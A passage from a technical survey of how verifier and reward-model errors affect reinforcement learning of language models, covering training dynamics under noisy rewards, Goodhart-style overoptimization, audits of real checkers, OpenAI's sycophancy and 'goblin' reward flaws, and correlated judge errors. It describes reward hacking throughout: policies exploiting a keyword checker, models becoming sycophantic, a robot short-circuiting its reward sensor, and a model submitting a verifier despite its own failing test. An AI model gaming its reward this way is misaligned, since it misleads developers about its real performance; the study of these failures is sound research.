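A policy that always writes the word has $f = 1$ and an expected reward of 1, even if none of its answers is right. At that point J has fallen from 0.8 to 0. A perfect policy also has an expected reward of 1. Because the checker rewards both policies equally, which one training reaches depends on which is easier to learn.

The checker can push training in the wrong direction well before that. Suppose a change of style makes the word 10 percentage points more common in wrong answers but lowers accuracy by 5 points. The expected reward rises from 0.52 to 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.545, so training reinforces the change. With the coin-flip checker, the same change lowers the expected reward to 0.48.

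Systematic false negatives don't create a false optimum of this kind. If a checker accepts no wrong answers but rejects a share $g$ of the policy's right ones, the expected reward is $a(1-g)$. This reaches 1 only when the policy is always right and avoids the right answers that the checker rejects. Learning stalls only on problems where the checker rejects every right answer the policy can produce. Egashira and colleagues found in experiments that systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, while systematic false positives could stop or reverse it.

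### How fast GRPO removes wrong answers

The identity ranks policies but doesn't describe how training moves between them. *Rate or Fate?* derives an equation for this. It follows $p$, the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly, and it starts from the average advantage of right and wrong outputs. Their average proxy rewards differ by J, and GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the gap in average advantage is

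$$\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}, \qquad \sigma(p) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = 1 - e_+ - J p$$

where $q$ is the share of outputs that the verifier accepts. A language model produces $p$ by passing an adjustable number through an S-shaped function. A training step moves that number by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the gap, and converting the move back into a probability brings in another factor of $p(1-p)$. With learning rate $\eta$, this gives

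$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

J is the only factor on the right-hand side of the equation that can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of change. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the equation predicts no systematic change. The paper's title sums up its claim that, as long as J is positive, errors affect the rate of learning but not its fate.

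The derivation assumes steps small enough that clipping has no effect to a first approximation. It therefore can't settle the dispute over random rewards, because Shao and colleagues attributed the gains from those rewards to clipping.

*Rate or Fate?* estimates that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Solving the equation shows that the slowdown depends on how accurate the policy has to become. With 25% of verdicts flipped at random, going from 40% to 90% accuracy takes 2.3 times as long as with a correct reward, and reaching 99% takes almost five times as long. The coin-flip checker, which makes no false negatives, adds only about 17% to the time to reach 90%.

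False negatives cause the late slowdown. When nearly every output is right, an error-free reward hardly varies, so dividing by its standard deviation magnifies the few differences that remain. False negatives keep the standard deviation high, which prevents this magnification, so the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) is more optimistic. It concludes that the main effect of symmetric flips disappears exactly, because they multiply the expected reward by a constant and add another, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both. But GRPO normalises the flipped rewards of each group, not their expected values. Flips increase the standard deviation of those rewards, so the gap in advantages shrinks by more than the factor J. At 20% accuracy, flipping 10% of verdicts reduces the gap to 73% of its clean value.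 The optimiser, Adam, can make up some of this loss because it enlarges updates when gradients are small.

Hou's measurements are consistent with a mild slowdown. In two runs with 10% of rewards flipped, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics improved 91% and 106% as much as it did with clean rewards. In two runs with 30% flipped, it improved 61% and 83% as much after 60 steps.

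### What happened on programming problems

*Rate or Fate?* tests the theory in the programming experiment described earlier. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems. The table shows the average over five runs after 1,410 training steps.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
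| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts. The runs ended while the policies trained on noisy rewards were behind, so it is still unknown whether they would eventually catch up.

The equation also predicts a slow decline at a J of −0.1, because this is close to zero, but the policy quickly lost nearly all its ability. *Rate or Fate?* suggests that outputs grew too long as performance fell. The training software gives unfinished outputs a reward of zero, which would add false negatives and push J lower.

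The two settings with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.3 points, or about eight validation problems. The paper links the greater harm from false positives to the two speeds of late learning, but those speeds suggest that false positives do less harm, since training without false negatives should finish faster.

The advantage gap at low accuracy explains the result better. At 12.8% accuracy, a verifier with only false negatives accepts few outputs, so $\sigma(p)$ is small and the gap is large. For very large groups, the equation gives learning speeds of 52% of the clean speed with false negatives and 23% with false positives. Calculating over every possible group of eight gives a smaller difference, 33% with false negatives and 27% with false positives, because 73% of groups under the false-negative verifier receive no reward and provide no learning signal. In the experiment, the policy made 40% of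 the clean gain with false negatives and 23% with false positives. The match is only rough, since the calculation treats all problems as equally hard.

The same formula predicts that false negatives become worse than false positives once the policy is right more than half the time, so false positives may be worse only on hard tasks. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports another comparison at equal J, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and six benchmarks. The model's average score fell from 48.4 to 47.8 with 10% false negatives and to 46.8 with 10% false positives. This supports the claim that false positives can be worse but doesn't test the predicted reversal.

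*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tests the theory on natural errors. It trains models with weak test suites that accept too many wrong programs but still accept right ones at a higher rate, so J is above zero. As predicted, false positives did not become more common in any of three model families. But in two of the families their share stayed flat instead of shrinking, even when training ran twice as long. The paper leaves open whether they would eventually disappear.

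### When random errors do change the result

Training runs end after a fixed number of steps, so a policy that learns more slowly usually finishes worse. Noise multiplies the time needed to learn a problem, so it delays hard problems the most. Even with a correct reward, the equation implies that a problem the policy initially solves 1% of the time takes four times as long to reach 90% as one it initially solves 40% of the time.

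A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. Under the simple objective from the opening section, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by $e^{\bar r/\beta}$, where $\bar r$ is that output's average proxy reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. For random errors, this means

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{a_0}{1-a_0}\; e^{J/\beta}$$

where $a_0$ is the starting accuracy. Reducing J from 1 to 0.5 therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

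If the policy initially solves a problem 1% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath, the best policy under a correct reward solves it practically every time. With a J of 0.2, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, and accuracy stops at 60%, however long training runs. *Rate or Fate?* similarly finds that under GRPO with a KL penalty, accuracy settles between its starting value and 100%, and a lower J leaves it closer to the start.

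The theory also applies only if the policy sometimes finds right answers. Hou's model solved only 0.08% of problems without worked examples in its prompt. At that rate, all eight outputs are wrong in 99.4% of groups, and those groups give no signal with a correct verifier. Adding three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups contain both right and wrong answers.

False positives make this situation harder to notice. If the verifier also accepts 20% of wrong answers at random, about 83% of the all-wrong groups contain both accepted and rejected outputs. The policy then gets many updates, but almost all of them favour one wrong answer over another. These updates cancel out on average, though any one run can drift.

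### Redrawn errors and fixed errors

The analysis so far assumes that the checker makes a fresh random choice each time. If the policy writes the same wrong answer 100 times, the coin-flip checker accepts it about 20 times, so that answer's average reward is close to 0.2. Every right answer averages 1, so the policy can learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones by trying each often enough.

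Now suppose the checker flips a coin once for each possible output and keeps that verdict forever. An audit of fixed outputs would give the same error rates as before. But some wrong answers now get a reward of 1 every time, and scoring them again won't reveal the error.

The KL formula shows how this changes the optimum. Before training, 40% of outputs are right, 12% are wrong but accepted, and 48% are wrong and rejected. As the KL penalty approaches zero, the best policy under redrawn errors approaches 100% accuracy. Under fixed errors, the best policy multiplies the probabilities of right answers and accepted wrong answers by the same factor, so accuracy levels off at 40/52, or 77%. The keyword checker has the same optimum. With no penalty, every mix of right answers and accepted wrong answers earns the same reward in both of these cases.

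The keyword rule is easier for a policy to exploit than fixed coin flips. The wrong answers that the coin flips accept have nothing in common, and a language model rarely writes the same long text twice, so it would have little chance to learn which ones are accepted. In practice, fixed flips would act much like redrawn ones. The keyword rule accepts a family of related outputs, so a policy that succeeds with one learns how to produce others.

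The effect of a reward error therefore depends on what the error is attached to. If an answer key contains a wrong number, the checker rewards every solution that ends in that number, however it is worded. A policy that sees the problem several times can learn to give the wrong number.

Flips that change each time a prompt comes up, like those of Plesner and colleagues, exclude this possibility.

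Hou shows that the same error rate can do much more harm when nothing averages out the errors. The untrained model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions, and the verifier selected one answer per question. Choosing at random gave 20.9% accuracy, and a perfect verifier gave 77.2%. Flipping 10% of the verdicts reduced accuracy to 53.1%, which lost 43% of the possible gain over random choice, while the policy trained with 10% of verdicts flipped lost almost nothing.

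Selection is so sensitive to random errors because the verifier scores each answer only once, so a wrong answer accepted by chance keeps its score. On a hard question where only one of the 32 answers is right, a verifier that flips 10% of its judgments accepts about three wrong answers as well, and the final choice is right only about 27% of the time.

Hou also replaced the verifier with one that checked only the answer's format. The policy learned to use the right format 97% of the time, but in two runs it kept only 30% and 16% of the gain from training with clean rewards. Repeated sampling doesn't help because the error is the same every time.

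### Large errors and the KL penalty

A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 can be wrong by at most 1, but many reward models score outputs on an open-ended scale, where a single error can be enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty protects the policy from such errors. It writes the proxy reward as $V + X$, where $V$ is the output's true quality and $X$ is the error.

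The answer depends on how quickly errors in the starting policy's outputs become rarer as their size increases. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose the policy shifts a small probability $c/t$ onto outputs whose error is above $t$. This raises the average proxy reward by about $c$ or more. For large $t$, the KL divergence is approximately

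$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}$$

If $P(X>t)$ is $e^{-t}$, the logarithm grows about as fast as $t$, so the KL divergence stays near $c$ however large $t$ is. If $P(X>t)$ is $1/t^3$, the logarithm grows much more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as $t$ increases. In this second case, a policy could raise the average reward by 10 using errors above 1,000, with a KL divergence of about 0.15, or using errors above a million, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003.

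A policy this close to its starting point behaves almost exactly as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that its average true quality therefore barely changes if $V$ is light-tailed, while its proxy reward can be arbitrarily high. They name this result after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. The problem also can't occur when rewards are bounded, as they are with ordinary verifiers.

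Tests of two open reward models also gave no clear evidence of heavy tails. These tests included a search for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would raise the average reward by about 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and the distribution of scores is indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

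A companion theorem covers the good case, in which error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. Weakening the KL penalty then raises average true quality without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate it. They suspect that dependence between error and quality, rather than heavy tails, explains why policies trained against small reward models got worse in earlier experiments.

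High scores can be misleading even when errors are unbiased, meaning they average zero at every level of quality. In one example, quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with a quality between −1 and 1 have random scoring errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs are scored without error. An output scoring 6 is then far more likely to be a mediocre one with a lucky error than an excellent one, so selecting very high scores yields outputs with a quality of at most about 1.

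A correction such as Wang and colleagues' surrogate reward makes the reward correct on average for each true reward value. That is enough when errors are redrawn each time an output is scored. If errors stay attached to particular outputs, a policy can still learn to produce the outputs that are scored too high.

### Corruption as a function of the state

Everitt and colleagues build fixed errors into the definition of the problem. In their model, an agent moves between states that each have a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one, and this function can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

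To prove their impossibility theorem, they take any world with true reward $R$ and construct a second world with true reward $1-R$, choosing the corruption so that the observed rewards are the same in both. The agent can't tell the worlds apart, so it acts the same way in each. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so doing well in one requires doing badly in the other. Without assumptions about the corruption, every agent's worst-case regret, or shortfall from the best possible policy, is therefore at least half of the largest regret any agent could have.

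Everitt and colleagues then make the task much easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, letting the agent reach any state and stay there, and assuming that states with high true reward are common. An agent that maximises observed reward can still have nearly the worst possible regret, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt. An agent designed to account for corruption can do just as badly, since its observations don't reveal which states are corrupt.

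Under the same assumptions, a less ambitious agent does better. A quantilising agent visits every state, sets a threshold $\delta$, and picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least $\delta$. Suppose at most $q$ of $N$ states are corrupt. Since high rewards are common, at least $(1-\delta)N$ states pass the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most $q/((1-\delta)N)$. Any other pick has a true reward of at least $\delta$. The best threshold is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/N}$, and it guarantees that

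$$\text{average regret} \le 1 - \left(1-\sqrt{q/N}\right)^2$$

The average regret is at most about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.69 if 20% are. The last limit gives little protection. The method depends on corrupt states being much rarer than good ones.

The keyword checker is a comparable case for language models. Choosing at random among the untrained policy's accepted outputs gives 77% accuracy, the same as training with a very weak KL penalty. Both methods raise the share of accepted outputs but keep those outputs in their original proportions, so neither concentrates on outputs that exploit the checker's flaw.

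Everitt and colleagues add that if the environment placed corrupt states at random, choosing at random "would achieve nothing". Random choice helps because corruption tends to lie where a reward-maximising agent would go. A benchmark that corrupts rewards at random could therefore fail to show this benefit, and rank the method below others that would do worse against a real flaw.

The other remedy is to give the agent more information. If rewards vary randomly, the agent can revisit each state until it knows the average. Revisiting doesn't help with corruption, because the shower gives the same false reading every time. However, the agent can learn the true reward if it can also observe the shower's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ different states, since a majority of those must be correct. For a language model, the equivalent would be checking an output with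 verifiers that don't share the same flaw, because running the keyword checker again would add no information.

### Which proxies are safe to maximise

Skalse and colleagues compare two rewards only by how they rank policies, regardless of where errors come from. A pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Under their full theorem, a pair is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if at least one reward is constant, the case mentioned in the opening section, or both rewards rank every policy in the same order.

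Random errors with a positive J fall under this exception. The expected proxy reward is $e_- + Ja$, which ranks policies in the same order as $a$, so the proxy is unhackable in expectation. The keyword checker is hackable because a policy that is always wrong but always writes the word has an expected proxy reward of 1, while a policy that is right 99% of the time and never writes the word has an expected proxy reward of 0.99.

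The result is stricter than it may seem, as the example of a cleaning robot shows. Each of three clean rooms is worth 1 to the owner, but the robot's proxy reward is 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot follows a fixed plan, a higher proxy reward never means fewer clean rooms. But a plan that involves chance can earn a higher proxy reward while cleaning fewer rooms on average. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen is worth 2 to the owner but earns a proxy reward of 1. Cleaning the attic and bedroom with 60% probability, and otherwise doing nothing, averages 1.2 on both measures.

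The problem remains even among policies with nearly maximal proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem holds for any set of policies that includes all small variations around some policy. If the set is finite, any true reward has some useful proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to it. This exception doesn't apply to language models, because training adjusts their probabilities continuously.

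A hackable proxy does not necessarily cause hacking, because the definition counts every pair of policies that the proxy misranks, including pairs that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Laidlaw and colleagues agree, so they propose a looser one that uses the base policy as the standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies that standard to the policy that maximises the proxy.

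On the untrained policy's outputs, both hypothetical checkers have a correlation of 0.78 with the true reward, so both count as reasonable proxies. Under the coin-flip checker, the policy that maximises the proxy is always right, but under the keyword checker, many policies achieve the maximum proxy reward, with accuracies ranging from 0% to 100%. Neither the correlation nor J is enough to predict which of these policies training will produce. The outcome depends on how often the policy already writes the keyword and whether the answers containing it tend to be right.

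## What errors real reward models and verifiers make

The keyword checker is hypothetical, but audits have compared the verdicts of reward sources used in actual training with more trusted verdicts. These audits show that natural errors differ from random flips in four ways: they go mostly in one direction, depend on features of the prompt or output, cluster together, and become more or less common as the policy changes.

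### Which way the errors lean

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues ran three popular checkers on model answers to problems from four mathematics training sets and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers. On a set of general-science questions, one checker accepted only 47% of the correct answers.

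According to Gupta and Joshi, *TinyV* (2025) instead examined 226,000 responses that a mathematics checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. That figure is a share of the rejections, whereas a false negative rate is a share of the right answers. Suppose a checker rejects every wrong answer and 14% of right ones. If the policy is right 80% of the time, the checker rejects 112 right answers and 200 wrong ones in every 1,000, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes. If the policy is right half the time, the figure is 12%. The two audits may therefore describe equally good checkers.

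A checker's error rate also depends on its settings, so knowing which library a study used is not enough to determine it. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites, and two configurations of a single library disagreed on half of them.

Test suites tend to err the other way, because a wrong program passes if it behaves correctly on the tested inputs. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. *SWE-ABS* (2026) finds that some of the benchmark's tests never run the code that a patch affects, and others run it without checking its behaviour closely enough. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests from SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the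 original tests, or about 20%. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor wrote new tests for each accepted patch, and a test counted only if the patch failed it and the reference solution passed. These tests rejected 26.8% of the accepted patches.

Both figures partly measure difference from a reference solution, and some differences are legitimate. The SWE-ABS team found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour specific to the reference patch, and it revised or removed them before the main evaluation. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, Gupta and Joshi report that only about half of the apparent false positives were wrong programs on inspection.

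Tests also reject working code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, chosen from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these problems had tests that reject correct solutions. The share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, since models fail more often on problems with such tests, but it is at least 16% based on the audited problems alone.

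Verifiers written by language models tend to reject valid solutions more often than they accept invalid ones. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 agent tasks and asked them to write programs that accept valid solutions and reject invalid ones. Depending on the model, these programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. In one banking task, the program rejected all nine valid solutions because the model had left a permitted look-up off its list of allowed operations. The model submitted the program even though its own test of a valid solution had failed.

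Yin and colleagues also audited the verifiers that came with the original benchmarks. They dropped all 37 tasks from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because its grading code counted skipped tests as passes.

Language models that judge outputs directly lean towards accepting them, though there are exceptions. The first three rows of this table come from studies that Gupta and Joshi summarise, and the last comes from Yin and colleagues' best-scoring model.

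| Verifier | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs not accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on answers including artificially corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Programs written by GPT-6 Astra for agent tasks | at most 5.4% | 32.6% | 0.62 |

Randomly flipping 20% of verdicts gives a J of 0.6, close to the last two rows, but it accepts 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of correct ones, so its errors favor neither direction. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. The results on code fit this well, since developers' tests often accept wrong programs, while tests written by models mostly err by rejecting correct ones.

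### Which prompts and outputs are affected

*TinyV* traces most of the false negatives it found to differences in language, formatting and notation, with language the most common cause. A verifier is likely to reject a correct answer in the wrong language every time the policy submits it.

Learned reward models have no explicit rules to inspect. People usually suspect them of favouring superficial features, such as length, formatting, flattery or agreement with the user. Their accuracy also depends on the kind of prompt. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested ten reward models on pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair four times and kept the pairs on which at least three verdicts agreed. A reward model was correct if it gave the better answer the higher score, so guessing would be correct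 half the time.

One of them, Beaver-7B, was correct on 61.8% of the pairs about harmlessness but on only 25.4% of one set about helpfulness. Reversing all its choices on that set would have given the right answer for about three-quarters of the pairs. On RewardBench, another collection of answer pairs, its accuracy was 87.4% for chat and 29.6% for safety. The model was good at chat prompts and systematically wrong on safety prompts, but its RewardBench average of 59.2% could also have come from a weak model that makes random errors on every kind of prompt.

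These reward models are old, and GPT-4's verdicts also contain errors. The best of the ten, Starling-34B, scored between 74% and 80% on every HH-RLHF subset. But *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that even models with up to 340 billion parameters still give high scores to some low-quality responses.

Language models acting as judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that on short replies containing no solution, the average false positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Larger judges were not reliably less prone to this error. An audit of ordinary answers would not reveal the problem, because ordinary answers rarely resemble these replies.

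Judges that see no answer key also reject more correct responses when the problem is hard. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied such judges in *Variation in Verification*. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge often solves the problem itself and compares answers, so it rejects a correct response when its own solution is wrong. They detected this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems. A policy trained on these verdicts would lose the most signal on hard problems, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

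### Two faulty rewards at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably increased the sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI does not describe a training run that removed only the new reward.

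The update looked good in offline evaluations, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive user data. Two days after completing the rollout, the company recognised the problem from early usage and user feedback, and it began a full rollback the next day.

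The trial was poorly suited to catching this error. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the metrics it uses in such trials, so the test partly shared the bias of the reward it was meant to check. A gold reward has to come from a source other than these ratings.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI looked into the model's verbal habits and found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since its launch. The level didn't seem alarming, and the cause remained unknown.

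The first strong clue came with GPT-5.4. Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined, whereas random errors would have favoured them in roughly half.

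The habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the setting where training had rewarded it. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's outputs as training data reinforced the habit. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5, which was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, also mentioned goblins.

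Mentioning a goblin once does little harm to an answer, so a check of the reward's overall accuracy could easily have missed this flaw. OpenAI found it by comparing the scores of answers to the same task with and without one feature, which requires someone to suspect that feature first.

### Errors that occur together

If judges made mistakes independently, a panel could outvote each judge's errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested for this independence in nine language models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators served as the correct answer.

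The nine judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ above $1/\bar\rho$, or about 2.6.

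The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of the items are ambiguous, and a judge that disagrees with the human majority is not always mistaken. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. On answer pairs from RewardBench, they were equivalent to 1.99.

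Newer models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each model judged 91% to 93% of the pairs correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as only 1.4 independent judges. The correlation is a rough estimate because there were so few errors to compare (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). A panel of ten weaker judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 on a larger set and counts as 3.5 independent judges.

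More independence among judges doesn't guarantee more accurate verdicts. Adding five weak judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three frontier judges on their own reached 93.3%.

These measurements weaken the hope from the previous section that verifiers with different flaws could correct one another. Kohli found almost as much correlation between model families (0.389) as within them (about 0.44), so using judges from different companies may not help much. Neither study trained a policy on a panel's verdicts.

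Errors also cluster within a prompt. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes MBPP's false positives as persistent and tied to particular tasks. MBPP has three tests per task, while the extended version has roughly a hundred. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the false positives. Incorrect answer keys similarly concentrate errors on particular prompts.

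For rule-based checkers, Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between errors on eight answers to the same prompt, though the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it. Eight such errors carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, by the formula above.

This clustering differs from both common ways of flipping rewards. Flipping a whole group's rewards reverses the advantages, and flipping rewards independently changes them at random, but a program that rejects every solution to a task gives the policy no signal from that task. Plesner and colleagues' experiment with unequal error rates comes closer because it can erase the signal from a whole group. However, it draws new errors each time, while a faulty program keeps rejecting solutions to the same task.

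### Error rates that change with the policy

A judge's error rates can depend on which model it judges. Zhou and colleagues measured this by having 15 models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, was 32% for mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so a different choice of problems does not explain the difference.

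Strong models' errors may be harder for a judge to notice because the reasoning around them is consistent. Weak models contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while strong models more often make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

Overall accuracy can rise despite this decline. Suppose the judge accepts every right answer. If half of a policy's answers are wrong and the judge catches 68% of them, 84% of its verdicts are correct. If training reduces the wrong answers to 10% of the total but the judge now catches only 17% of them, about 92% of its verdicts are correct, even though J has fallen from 0.68 to 0.17.

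Zhou and colleagues compared finished models, but a single policy's outputs may change differently during training. Gupta and Joshi summarise more direct evidence from a training study in which a judge credited medical answers for meeting criteria on a list. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, the share showed no such trend.

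False negatives can drift as well. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based checker missed more right answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated to compare. But drift is not inevitable: as the previous section described, the false positives in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did not become more common during training.

### An accidental sign flip

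A software bug produced the closest natural counterpart to the inverted rewards used in some benchmarks. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that a code change reversed the sign of the reward during an experiment at OpenAI. Annotators were instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write such text fluently. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

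The bug gave the reward a J of −1, and training moved in the direction the theory predicts. Unlike the errors in the audits above, the bug was easy to detect, because anyone who read a few of the highest-scoring outputs would have noticed it.

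## Testbeds that train against a learned reward and score with a trusted one

OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy and GPT-5.1's goblins only after release. A testbed with a trusted "gold" reward is meant to expose such flaws during training. The experimenter trains or chooses a proxy reward whose errors arise naturally, optimises a policy against it, and saves the policy at intervals. The gold reward, which is never used in training, then scores each saved version. Plotting the proxy and gold scores against the amount of optimisation shows whether they rise together or diverge. The experimenter doesn't need to suspect a particular flaw beforehand.

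### Gold scores that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out the standard version of this procedure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It compared 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used its choices to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

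They then optimised a policy against each proxy in two ways: PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-*n* sampling. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates *n* outputs from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to 0. The gold score then follows

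$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimisation reduces it. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000.

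*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. The paper uses GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

The fall in the gold score matters for the comparison with random corruption, because independent noise can't easily produce it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both with a mean of zero. If both follow bell curves, the expected gold score of an output with proxy score $\hat x$ is

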